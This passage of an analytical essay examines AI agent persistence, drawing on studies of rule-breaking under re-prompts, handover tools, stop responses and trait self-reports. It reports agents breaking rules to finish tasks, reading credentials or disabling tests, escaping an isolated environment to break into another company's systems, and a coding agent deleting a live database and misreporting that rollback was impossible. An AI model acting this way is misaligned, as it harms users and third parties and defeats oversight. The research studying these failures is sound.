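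A high violation rate also isn't the same as persistence. GLM 5.3 almost never broke a rule, yet with the settings on it made more tool calls than any other model. Models that broke rules frequently often made few calls, because breaking a rule is a quick way to finish. The comparison is a little unfair, since an agent that keeps the rules also gets more re-prompts, but even with the settings off, GLM 5.3 made about twice as many calls as gpt-oss-120b. A developer who wants an agent that works hard within the rules would probably choose GLM 5.3, but the word "persistent" is too vague to help her identify it.

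### What the re-prompts added

In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that had only one of its two signatures. It stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for the second signature. After its second re-prompt, it wrote that the university reserved one option for payments a bank had returned, then used that option to make the payment. When the user stated the rule in the request, the model withheld the payment through all six re-prompts.

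Such cases account for only about half of the increase. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only when the settings were on, and in 50% of those pairs it did so before any re-prompt arrived. The agent had not yet tried to stop, so the harness could not have been masking a stop. The completion instructions at the start must have changed what the model did, unless the difference between the two runs was due to chance.

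Some of it was probably chance, because each combination of model, task and settings ran only once. Lee and colleagues' tables imply that in 83 pairs the agent broke the rule only when the settings were off. If chance also explains about 83 of the 439 pairs in which it broke the rule only when they were on, and those violations happened before any re-prompt, then re-prompts were involved in 220 of the remaining 356 pairs, or about 60%. This small correction makes Lee and colleagues' estimate that re-prompts contributed "at most half" too low as an upper limit.

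The wording of the re-prompt seems to matter more than the extra turn. In a further test, the harness sent only the notice that the message did not come from the user, with no request to continue. For 23 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, the violation rate did not differ significantly from the rate with the settings off. The exception was gpt-oss-120b with rules in documents, where the rate rose from 62.9% to 75.3%. With 24 comparisons, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one would show a difference that strong by accident.

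So a re-prompt both blocks a stop, as packing keeps a glass from breaking, and acts as a new trigger. Some models respond to it by trying something they had previously left alone. The settings also raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41 and the input tokens from 255,000 to 934,000 per run, on tasks where the agent should have stopped early.

### A user who asks for reasons

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, used fewer tasks but also varied what the user did while the agent worked. An agent could complete the three tasks only by deleting records under a legal hold, releasing software without approval, or sending a partner the details of customers protected by a privacy policy. Adding a completion sentence and up to six re-prompts raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The harness's own completion instructions stayed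 in place throughout, so this increase is in addition to any effect they had.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model of the four, went from no violations in 48 runs to violations in 27.1% of runs. Its rate was 68.8% on the legal-hold task, 12.5% on the customer-list task and zero on the software-release task. The three open models broke the release rule more often than the other two rules, in 97.9% of their runs. Neither Luna's average nor the open models' results would therefore be a good guide to how Luna behaves on a particular task.

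With the re-prompts still on, the researchers added a simulated user who responded whenever the agent marked a step as complete or tried to stop. When this user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, the violation rate for the three open models fell to 41.7%, from 68.8% with no user. The rate was 65.3% when the user instead told the agent "I trust you. Keep going."

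Lee and colleagues conclude that only a questioning user brings the violation rate back to roughly where it stood without the extra persistence. The evidence that the questions themselves matter is weaker than this suggests. When the user's turn consisted only of a note that there was no response, the rate fell to 47.2% (68 violations out of 144). The questioning user's runs contained 60 out of 144, a difference that could easily be chance. The runs with a user also held the agent's first change for approval and paused it regularly, which may explain much of the drop. The trusting user's message includes an instruction to complete the task, which may be why it led to more violations than silence did.

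Lee and colleagues reduced violations in some models with a written instruction to keep notes on what the agent was doing and what each decision was based on. With no user present, the violation rate across Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b and Luna fell from 51.4% to 35.4%. But gpt-oss-20b's own rate stayed at 54.2% even though it kept the notes in all 48 runs, so writing down reasons was not enough to change what it did.

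The persistence settings clearly helped on problems that an agent could solve. On ten hard optimisation problems, they raised the proportion of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. The average quality score rose from 0.628 without the settings to 0.650 with the completion sentence before any re-prompt, and to 0.780 after six re-prompts, with little gain after the fourth. Most of the improvement here came from the re-prompts, whereas the opening instructions caused a large part of the harm in *Unfinished-Bench*. A developer who wants to limit over-persistence might therefore do better to cap the number of re-prompts and drop the completion sentence than to keep only the sentence, though nobody has compared these options on the same tasks.

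### Giving the agent a way to stop

One way to test whether an agent is more determined than a script is to give it a tool for reporting that a task is blocked. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing When to Stop*, with eight models and 19,371 runs. They took bug-fixing tasks that an agent could solve and damaged the environment in one of twelve ways, such as making the source files read-only. For most kinds of damage, they specified in advance what an agent had to observe before it had enough evidence of the problem. For read-only files, this was a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions.

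Over-persistence can be measured from the point where an agent has collected enough evidence to conclude that it needs outside help. When only outside help could fix the problem, agents without a tool for handing the task to a human reached this point in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and in 34.0% of runs they continued to the 80-step limit. With the tool, only 6.7% of runs reached the limit.

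Even without the tool, the agents could have ended those runs honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The tool also came with instructions to use it for lasting problems that the agent could not fix. Chen and colleagues did not test the tool and the instructions separately, so either could have caused the difference.

The models behaved very differently in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra never reached the step limit, with or without the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B reached it in less than 1% of runs without the tool, because it usually submitted unverified work, and it used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have. For Kimi K2.5, the tool cut the proportion of runs that reached the limit by 73 percentage points. Someone who watched Kimi K2.5 only in the basic harness would very likely call it relentless, but when the tool gave it an accepted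 way to hand over its task, it did so in 82.0% of blocked runs.

The agents rarely used the tool to escape work they could finish. On faults that cleared after a couple of retries, the agents handed over the task too early in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. Success rates on undamaged tasks changed by less than 4 percentage points for every model. Kimi K2.5's behavior is therefore fairly close to what one would expect from a determined and sensible person, although a minority of its blocked runs continued to the limit even with the tool.

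Over-persistence also led to unsafe requests, such as attempts to read protected credentials or disable tests. All those that Chen and colleagues found in the blocked runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The tool reduced the proportion of runs with such a request from 3.89% to 0.68%. Long runs give an agent more chances to do something unsafe, but run length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.5 Flash made such requests in 18.0% of blocked runs without the tool and several other models made hardly any.

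Chen and colleagues changed the harness again for Qwen3-Coder 30B. When the failures in a run matched a known pattern, the harness added a short reminder of what the agent had seen and suggested reviewing what work remained possible. Handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs on a new set of tasks. The evidence was already in the prompt before the reminder, so restating it at the right moment changed what the model did with information it already had.

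### Counting attempts to stop

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two open models difficult security tasks with a budget of 2,000 turns and counted stop responses, meaning responses with no tool call. When a stop response could end the run, 96.7% of runs with a DeepSeek model and 92.7% of runs with MiMo ended that way before the budget ran out.

Kang and colleagues then had the harness ask for more work after every stop response. The share of the DeepSeek model's turns that contained a stop response rose from 1.0% in turns 101–200 to 41.9% in turns 501–600. MiMo's rate also rose but stayed lower. An observer who checked only whether the runs were still going would have missed these increases.

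In terms of the earlier model of stopping, the average value of $h$ per turn rose about fortyfold. The simplifying assumption that a re-prompted agent goes back to work with $h$ unchanged is badly wrong here. An agent can also become more likely to stop without getting tired. The rise could come from a growing record of failures, from running out of approaches to try, or from the stop responses already in the prompt, which the agent may simply imitate. In that last case, the harness would be partly responsible for the responses it was overriding.

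Beliefs, or at least written judgements, may also affect how long a model persists. When the history grew too long, the model summarised it and started again from the summary. If the DeepSeek model wrote in the summary that some part of the goal was impossible, it gave its next stop response after 66 turns on average, compared with 116 otherwise. This is consistent with the model treating the judgement as a reason to give up, as Cohen and Levesque's agents do. But harder tasks could also lead the model both to make that judgement and to stop earlier.

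### Models that rarely gave up

In these experiments, the researchers varied persistence through a prompt or harness. Lee and colleagues warn that this may differ from persistence that comes from training, to which they attribute a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. People have disagreed about which words suit the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's measurements can be examined without settling that.

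Shortly before the connection with Hugging Face became public, OpenAI described an internal model trained for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their environment. The new model often kept trying, and in one evaluation it worked for an hour on a restriction that earlier models had given up on. This is some evidence that the difference lies in the model.

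However, OpenAI gives no rates for the comparison, and the new model was probably also more capable, which can by itself make an agent seem more persistent. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds for longer. Some of what looks like single-minded pursuit of a goal may therefore come from losing track of other instructions. Similarly, in PushBench, better record-keeping helped more than a ban on stopping.

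In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that its models rarely "gave up" on any task in the cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Part of the cause was therefore the reasoning budget, which belongs to the setup.

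An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and the test's creators say only that some tasks may be, so it is unclear how often the agents were over-persistent in the strict sense. OpenAI wants such models to work for a very long time on hard tasks that have a solution. But a task's difficulty doesn't make it permissible to break into another company's systems, and whether the task had a solution hardly affects that.

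The evidence of what training contributed is better. Agents sometimes earned reward in training by using parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one training run. If the tasks and the harness stayed much the same during that run, the increase must come from changes in the weights. It would then be part of the model and would carry over to any other harness.

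Yet the harness could suppress much of this behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. According to its report, the rate "can drop" more than a hundredfold when the model runs with a production harness and system prompt instead of the sparse prompts used in research. The report attributes this to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another. Both results are preliminary, and "can drop" presumably describes one of the better cases.

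The hundredfold drop concerns one forbidden way of continuing a task. OpenAI's figures don't show whether the agents in the production harness stopped sooner or worked just as long by permitted means. They also don't separate the effect of the harness from that of the system prompt, which in Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds. A model may become much safer after such a change without becoming less persistent, which is another reason to measure safety and persistence separately.

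### Model, harness or both

There is no single figure for how much of an agent's persistence comes from its model. The handover tool changed how often Kimi K2.5 reached the step limit by 73 percentage points, but the change for Qwen3-Coder 30B was less than one point, so the harness's contribution depends on the model. It also depends on which two harnesses one compares. Lee and colleagues' persistence settings roughly doubled the odds of a violation, while OpenAI's change of harness and prompt could reduce a different kind of violation by a factor of more than 100.

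Some dispositions seem to belong to the model. GLM 5.3 kept to the rules in 99% of document runs even with completion instructions and re-prompts, while gpt-oss-120b broke them in 65% of runs without either. Every model received the same prompts in the second condition, so the range of 0.5% to 66.0% is hard to explain except by differences between the models. But these are dispositions to keep or break certain rules, and GLM 5.3's record in particular is better evidence of where it stops than of how long it works.

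Very long runs are more often the work of the pair. After 500 turns, the DeepSeek model in Kang and colleagues' experiment tried to stop about two turns in five, and it was still running only because the harness kept sending it back. The model and harness together were persistent. The model alone was not, at least by then. (Those who accept extrinsic dispositions could say that the model is persistent for as long as that harness surrounds it, which leads to the same forecasts.)

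It is uncertain how much of a model's record would carry over to another harness. Lee and colleagues used versions of Hermes Agent in both of their studies, and none of these experiments moved a model between different companies' harnesses while keeping the tasks the same. Two models appear in both studies. Adding the persistence settings raised Gemma 4 31B's violation rate by 40 percentage points in the smaller study and by 15 in *Unfinished-Bench* with rules in documents. For gpt-oss-20b, the increases were 19 and 22 points. So even between two versions of one harness, the effect of such settings on a model can vary a great deal with the tasks and setup details.

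These comparisons still don't separate the effects of training from those of ability. OpenAI's long-running model differed from its predecessors in other ways besides its training for long tasks, and the open models differ from one another in size, data and much else. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, rewarding only one for long runs, and test both in the same harness on tasks with and without solutions.

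Persistence is also hard to tell apart from obedience. An agent that breaks a rule after a message telling it to keep going may be pursuing the goal, or it may be doing what the latest message asked. The models broke rules in documents much more often than rules in the user's request, most of which they kept. This fits the second explanation, as does Kimi K2.5's readiness to hand over its tasks once instructions said that it could. In the judged violations, the agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason, which fits both explanations.

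The developer can separate the model's contribution from the setup's by changing her agent's instructions. She should check whether the prompt behind her twenty logged runs told the agent to complete the task. She could then run the same tasks with that sentence removed, and again with a sentence telling the agent to stop and report as soon as anything blocks it. If it stops at once in the last condition, it was mostly following instructions, and "obedient" would have predicted its behavior better than "persistent". If it carries on, she has found a tendency that her prompt doesn't control, and she should put a limit in the harness before leaving the agent unattended with the contradictory tests.

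## Whether a trait shown in one situation predicts behaviour in others

Suppose the developer runs those checks and finds that her agent tends to keep working after failed tests, whatever her prompt says. Her company now wants it to search the research literature and negotiate prices with suppliers. If "persistent" means only that the agent tries again after a failed test, she has no basis for predicting how it will do either job. If the word refers to a trait, a disposition that shows in many kinds of situation, she can expect long searches and hard bargaining. People who call a colleague persistent usually mean the trait. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1920s about how far people have such traits, and researchers now apply some of their methods to agents.

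### The dispute over human traits

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and published the results in *Studies in Deceit* (1928). A child might mark her own test with the answer key in front of her, or report her own score in an athletic contest. Honesty in one setting was a poor guide to honesty in another, with correlations that averaged a little over 0.2. (A correlation of 1 means one measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help.) Within a single kind of situation, the children were much more consistent. Copying from an answer key on one test correlated at almost 0.8 with doing so on a similar test six months later.

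If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that a child who is more honest than most in one setting has about a 56% chance of being more honest than most in another, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance is about 80%.

Walter Mischel reviewed decades of personality research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that measured traits seldom correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, put the usual limit lower, at about 0.2. The philosopher John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that this evidence leaves little room for courage or honesty as people ordinarily understand them, but he allowed for narrow traits that depend on the circumstances. A sailor may be reliably brave in a storm and timid at a public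 meeting, so "brave in storms" predicts her behaviour better than "brave" does.

Some engineers already work with narrow traits. The method in *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives agents descriptions of one another's stable patterns, such as repeated failures or drifting from a goal, without assuming that these patterns are human-like traits.

William Fleeson defended broad traits in 2001 by defining a trait as a stable distribution of behaviour. On this view, an extravert is often quiet, but less often than an introvert. Several times a day for about two weeks, people in his study reported how they were behaving. The same person was often outgoing one hour and withdrawn the next, so behaviour at one moment was a poor predictor of behaviour at another. But each person's average over many moments was very stable, with correlations of around 0.9 between one part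 of the period and another. Because the data were self-reports, some of this stability may lie in how people see themselves.

Mischel and Fleeson can both be right. If behaviours in different situations all correlate with one another at $r$, the averages of two sets of $k$ behaviours correlate at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

which is 0.83 for $r = 0.2$ and $k = 20$. The correlation between one such average and a single new behaviour is only

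$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}} \approx 0.41,$$

and it can't rise above $\sqrt{r} \approx 0.45$ however many behaviours go into the average. So a broad trait can say a lot about the next twenty tasks and rather little about the next one.

The developer's position is worse than this, because her twenty runs all come from debugging, like twenty tests with an answer key. She would learn more about how the agent debugs from another two hundred, but very little about how it would deal with suppliers.

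### Agents across tasks

Some tendencies carry over from one kind of work to another. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 agent runs from 80 models and 50 harnesses, in 12 kinds of task that included software engineering, research and dialogue. They extracted 318 features from each run, covering what the agent did and the words it used, and subtracted the average effect of each task and harness. They kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, ranked the models similarly across tasks and distinguished one model from another. Only 79 features passed, and these formed six groups, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

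Persistence is missing from the list, but that is only weak evidence that it isn't a trait. Zhao and colleagues' action features describe the kinds of step an agent takes, their order and their timing. They can show that an agent repeated one kind of step several times in a row, which is not the same as continuing after failure.

The thresholds were also fairly lenient. The models' average scores on two tasks had to correlate at only 0.3, although averages should correlate more strongly than single acts. A feature could pass even if 90% of the remaining variation was between runs of the same model. A "planful" model is therefore rather like Fleeson's extravert, and the label allows only a loose prediction about any one run.

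The two games that Molinaro and colleagues used come closer to testing persistence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 stayed with their goals in both the potion game and the fishing game, and Centaur did so least in both. Qwen3 32B was less consistent, repeating its potions as often as GPT-5 but staying with its animals no longer than people did. Five models are too few to establish whether persistence in one situation predicts persistence in another, and neither game is much like a negotiation.

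Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, separated consistency on one task from consistency across tasks. They took 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software bugs and trained a program to predict success from 12 features, such as the number of steps. For each attempt, they calculated how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down, and compared the resulting profiles. A score of 1 means that the profiles match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 for repeated attempts at one bug and 0.83 across different bugs. An agent running on Llama 405B scored 0.35 and 0.07. Like the schoolchildren Hartshorne and May studied, it showed some consistency within a situation and almost none between situations.

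However, Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge that the three Llama agents may have scored lower than the commercial models because they shared a harness. In a direct comparison of the features, without the success predictor, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the groups disappeared. Another limitation is that every task was a bug fix.

None of these experiments measured whether persistence in debugging predicts persistence in negotiation, and it isn't obvious what persistence in negotiation would look like. It could mean sticking to a method, such as repeating one offer twenty times, or sticking to a goal, such as walking away from a supplier to get a lower price elsewhere. The developer would have to decide which she meant before she could check whether her agent's persistence in debugging carried over to negotiation.

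### Traits defined by behaviour

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, made an early attempt to define a model's traits without any claim about its internal states. They start from a measure $m$, which takes a set of prompts $c$ and responses $r$ and returns a score:

$$m(\langle (c_0,r_0),\dots,(c_n,r_n)\rangle) = s.$$

A trait is a particular score $s$ on some measure, such as the percentage of questions that a model answers truthfully, and a character is a list of scores on several measures. A model exhibits a trait consistently to the extent that its score stays close to $s$ over repeated samples from a given collection of prompts.

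An agent's trait score depends heavily on which prompts are used to measure it. Suppose an agent persists in 90% of debugging tasks and 20% of negotiations. In random samples of 100 tasks from an equal mixture, its score will usually stay within about five points of 55%. The agent then counts as consistently 55% persistent, but that figure is a poor predictor of its behaviour in either kind of task. To find out whether a trait carries over, researchers have to score the two kinds of task separately and compare the results. The definition permits this comparison but doesn't require it.

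Ward and colleagues also distinguish between stationary and reflective traits in long interactions. A stationary trait has the same distribution of scores throughout, regardless of earlier behaviour. A reflective trait has an expected score in each stretch of the interaction equal to its score in the previous stretch.

Suppose two agents each work through ten tasks in one long conversation and persist in nine of them. Both persist in nine of the next ten as well, and their logs look exactly alike. The developer then edits their histories so that each appears to have persisted in only three of the first ten. An agent whose trait is stationary will still persist in about nine of the next ten tasks, while one whose trait is reflective will persist in about three.

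Ward and colleagues ran experiments of this sort by filling the start of a conversation with answers they had chosen. GPT-4 gave harmful answers about as often whether or not the earlier answers were harmful, so this trait was approximately stationary. However, it gave more false answers after a long series of false ones, so its truthfulness was reflective. One model can therefore have both kinds of trait. An agent that has already made thirty attempts could make another partly because its history is full of attempts. Kang and colleagues' agents may have copied their own stop responses in much the same way.

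### Asking the model about itself

Asking an agent whether it is persistent would take much less work than testing it. Many researchers have tried something similar with personality questionnaires, and *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) checked the answers against behaviour. It used a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" human traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. Post-trained models answered more consistently than models that had only been pre-trained, with 40% less variability on the Big Five. Their scores on different traits were also related much as people's are. For example, higher conscientiousness went with higher self-regulation.

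Twelve post-trained models then did tasks that have known links to these traits in people:

- In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would lose it points.
- In a test of stereotyping, it matched names from different social groups with good or bad words.
- For honesty, it stated its confidence in factual answers and then stated it again on review. Han and colleagues scored both the accuracy of its confidence and the agreement between the two statements.
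- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then answered again after reading a user's opposite opinion.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. If the questionnaires had no connection with behaviour, the figure would be about 5%, so they do seem to carry some information. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, so predicting the direction from the ordinary meaning of a trait word would be little better than guessing. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the same direction as in people.

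Han and colleagues also assigned the models personas. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly increased their self-reported agreeableness but changed their sycophancy little or not at all, depending on the wording. A persona with strong self-regulation also changed the questionnaire answers but did not reliably change how many cards the models turned over.

These results have two weaknesses. Much of the analysis compares runs of one model under slightly different settings, which may differ too little to reveal a link. The Big Five also predict people's particular acts poorly, a complaint Mischel had made about traits in general.

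Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided both problems. He wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and compared models with one another. The models' answers were very consistent, but they correlated at only 0.09 on average with how 151 people rated the models' replies. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though with so few models even that could be chance. Contreras also found that the models' self-descriptions ranked them in unrelated ways when he asked about the same tendencies in two styles of question.

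More specific questions predict behaviour better under some conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models about one behaviour at a time, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the game they were given. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. The models answered either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The first two columns below show how well their answers predicted their behaviour. The last column shows how well their behaviour in one arrangement predicted their behaviour in the other.

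| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour across the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

With sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. When the questionnaire was no longer in the prompt, the behaviour changed and the link between the two disappeared. The stereotyping result is stable, but stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more bias. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between questionnaire answers and behaviour when the two came from separate conversations. If the developer asks her agent how persistent it intends to be, she should ask in a different conversation from the test.

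*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from questionnaires, finding that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles. It concedes that these may reflect common patterns of language and that the study did not check them against behaviour. The conclusion is compatible with Contreras's results, because giving steady answers to a questionnaire is itself a narrow disposition. Even steady answers can mislead, however. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to agree with statements that contradict each other, which distorts the usual statistics for reliability. Job applicants give more socially desirable answers when they are being evaluated, and *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which models did the same once they could infer that they were being evaluated.

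In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to place themselves on 464 scales, such as orderly to chaotic, and compared the answers with ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Most commercial models came out as a blend of hero and angel, and GPT-5's closest matches included Data, the conscientious android in *Star Trek*. Prama and colleagues contrast these profiles with public failures such as invented legal citations and a deleted database. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude erased a company's production data in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

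They conclude that models have learned to present themselves as careful without reliably being careful. That may well be true, but their evidence that models aren't reliably careful is weak. They ran no behavioural tests, and took the failures from court cases, press reports and other people's research. A single deletion doesn't show how often a model is careless. They don't say which version of Claude made the deletion, so it may not be one of the two that rated themselves.

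### An agent that said it had panicked

The best-known self-description by a coding agent comes from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He reported that it had deleted his live database after he told it to make no more changes without permission. When he asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked instead of thinking". Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion. There is therefore good evidence of the deletion, but the only evidence that the agent panicked is its own message.

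That message is very weak evidence of what led to the deletion. A later call to the model produced it from the prompt alone, which by then showed that the database was ruined and the user was angry. People who have made a terrible mistake at work often write that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could easily produce the same sentence whatever the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, which proved false when he did so.

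An engineer could test the word "panic" in two ways. She could restart the agent many times from the moment before the deletion and vary the pressure in the prompt, for example by adding or removing a deadline. If the agent panics, rash commands should be more common under pressure. She could also show the model a false log that lists the command as the agent's, when a faulty script actually deleted the data, and ask for an explanation. If the model's explanation is panic there as well, she can learn nothing about the original case from the explanation it gave.

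Self-reports can pass such tests. Barkan and colleagues collected models' estimates of their probability of success, and these were useful evidence because the models' decisions largely followed from them. Nobody has shown a similar link between a model's decisions and its report that it "panicked".

### Traits of a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character, much as an actor does. An actor playing Macbeth can say "I am afraid" without being afraid. On this view, the model was playing a remorseful programmer when it wrote the Replit agent's message.

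They add that the model hasn't necessarily settled on one character. In their example, a user plays a guessing game in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never chosen one. Lemkin could have regenerated the confession in the same way. If some versions had blamed panic and others a misread instruction, there would be no fact about which one had led even the character to act.

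Readers can predict that Sherlock Holmes will notice the mud on a visitor's boots, without knowing anything about Arthur Conan Doyle, because Holmes is observant in story after story. But he stays observant only because Conan Doyle keeps writing him that way. Similarly, an AI agent's character stays persistent only while the model, the prompt and the history keep producing persistent behaviour. For someone who follows Lewis, the causal basis of the persistence lies in the model, prompt and history, so the character is a convenient description of what they tend to produce, rather than a separate thing that has the trait.

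A trait description could still be useful if it showed which behaviours change together. The strongest evidence that it can comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One natural explanation is that secretly harming a user fits a malicious character, who would behave badly elsewhere too, while helping a teacher does not. On this explanation, narrow training produced something like a broad trait, though it appeared in only a minority of answers.

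Assigned personas look much less like real dispositions. Han and colleagues' agreeable persona changed what the models said about themselves but hardly changed their behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 fuller character descriptions, which generally made self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next. But nine models' self-reports had failed to predict their behaviour in a separate conversation, and they still failed to with the descriptions. Personas may have less effect than Betley and colleagues' changes to the weights because a persona only adds text to the prompt. The software around a model also matters. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), changing the location described in the prompt lowered conscientiousness scores by nearly 20 points in several cases for systems built with the agent framework AutoGen. Models without an agent framework changed less.

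Explanations that appeal to characters may be able to fit any behaviour after the fact. If the developer's agent persists in debugging but gives way at once to a supplier, a defender of the view can say that it played a dogged programmer in the first job and an obliging salesman in the second. That could be true, and she could look for evidence by changing the role in the prompt while keeping the task the same. But unless she can tell in advance which character a new job will bring out, she can predict no more from "it plays a persistent programmer" than from "it persists at programming".

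## When a disposition counts as a mental state

Suppose the developer finishes her tests and can predict, for most jobs, how long her agent will keep working and what will make it stop. A sceptical colleague could accept all her forecasts and still say that the agent isn't determined, because it doesn't want anything. Many philosophers would reply that wanting is itself a matter of dispositions, which gives her an argument:

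1. Determination involves wanting an outcome and believing it attainable.
2. To want or believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions.
3. Some agents have those dispositions.
4. So some agents can be determined.

The first premise is true but incomplete. Someone who wants a sandwich and knows there is bread in the kitchen isn't necessarily determined to have one. She would also have to keep to her plan when she found that the bread was mouldy and there was soup on the stove. Keeping to a plan in this way is also a disposition, and the developer can test for it by giving her agent a tool for handing over its task, so the gap in the premise doesn't support the colleague's position.

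"Attainable" also has to include unlikely goals. A climber can be determined to reach a summit she expects to miss, as long as she doesn't think reaching it is impossible. An agent could therefore be determined even if it gives its next attempt a 1% chance of working. It could not be determined if it had concluded that two tests contradict each other and kept editing the function only because the harness prompted it to. The colleague will do better to object to the second premise.

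### Dispositions with and without experience

Philosophers call the second premise dispositionalism. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply several versions of it to AI agents. In Robert Stalnaker's (1984) version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true.

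The definitions of belief and desire refer to each other because how someone acts on a desire also depends on her beliefs and other desires. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) retells an example from Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream will take the one in front of her only if she recognises it, and perhaps not if taking it would leave her owing a favour. An agent that rewrites a failing test may want the tests to pass, or it may want a correct function and believe that the test is wrong. The developer can tell which by adding a user message confirming that the test is correct. An agent that wanted a correct function should then leave the test alone, while one that only wanted the tests to pass could still rewrite it.

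Hilary Putnam raised a harder problem by describing perfect actors, who are in pain but have no disposition to show it. Block also mentions the reverse case of perfect pretenders, who show every sign of pain without feeling any. A model that plays a determined engineer might be such a pretender. But a human actor has other desires, which show when the play ends. If the model never drops the part under any circumstances, a dispositionalist will ask what makes it a pretence. This challenge is reasonable for desire but much less convincing for pain.

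Stalnaker's version is narrow, because none of its dispositions involves conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wide version, on which a believer is also disposed to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised when things turn out otherwise. He treats a being with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline case. If coding agents have no experiences, there may be no definite answer to whether one of them wants the tests to pass. On the stricter hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so an agent that can't feel pleasure wants nothing, however persistently it acts.

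Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer the narrow version. They argue that a person could act from duty alone, with a desire to do right that gives her no pleasure. They also imagine advanced aliens whose beliefs and desires we could recognise while still unsure whether they were conscious. The dutiful person is a good counterexample to the hedonic theory. The aliens are less of a problem for Schwitzgebel, who can say that we would recognise them as at least borderline believers and would have to learn more before concluding anything stronger.

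### Interpretivism and its marionettes

Interpretivists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that let an observer best explain and predict its behaviour as that of a rational agent. This alone could imply that a thermometer has beliefs, so Dennett adds that describing a system as having beliefs and desires must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

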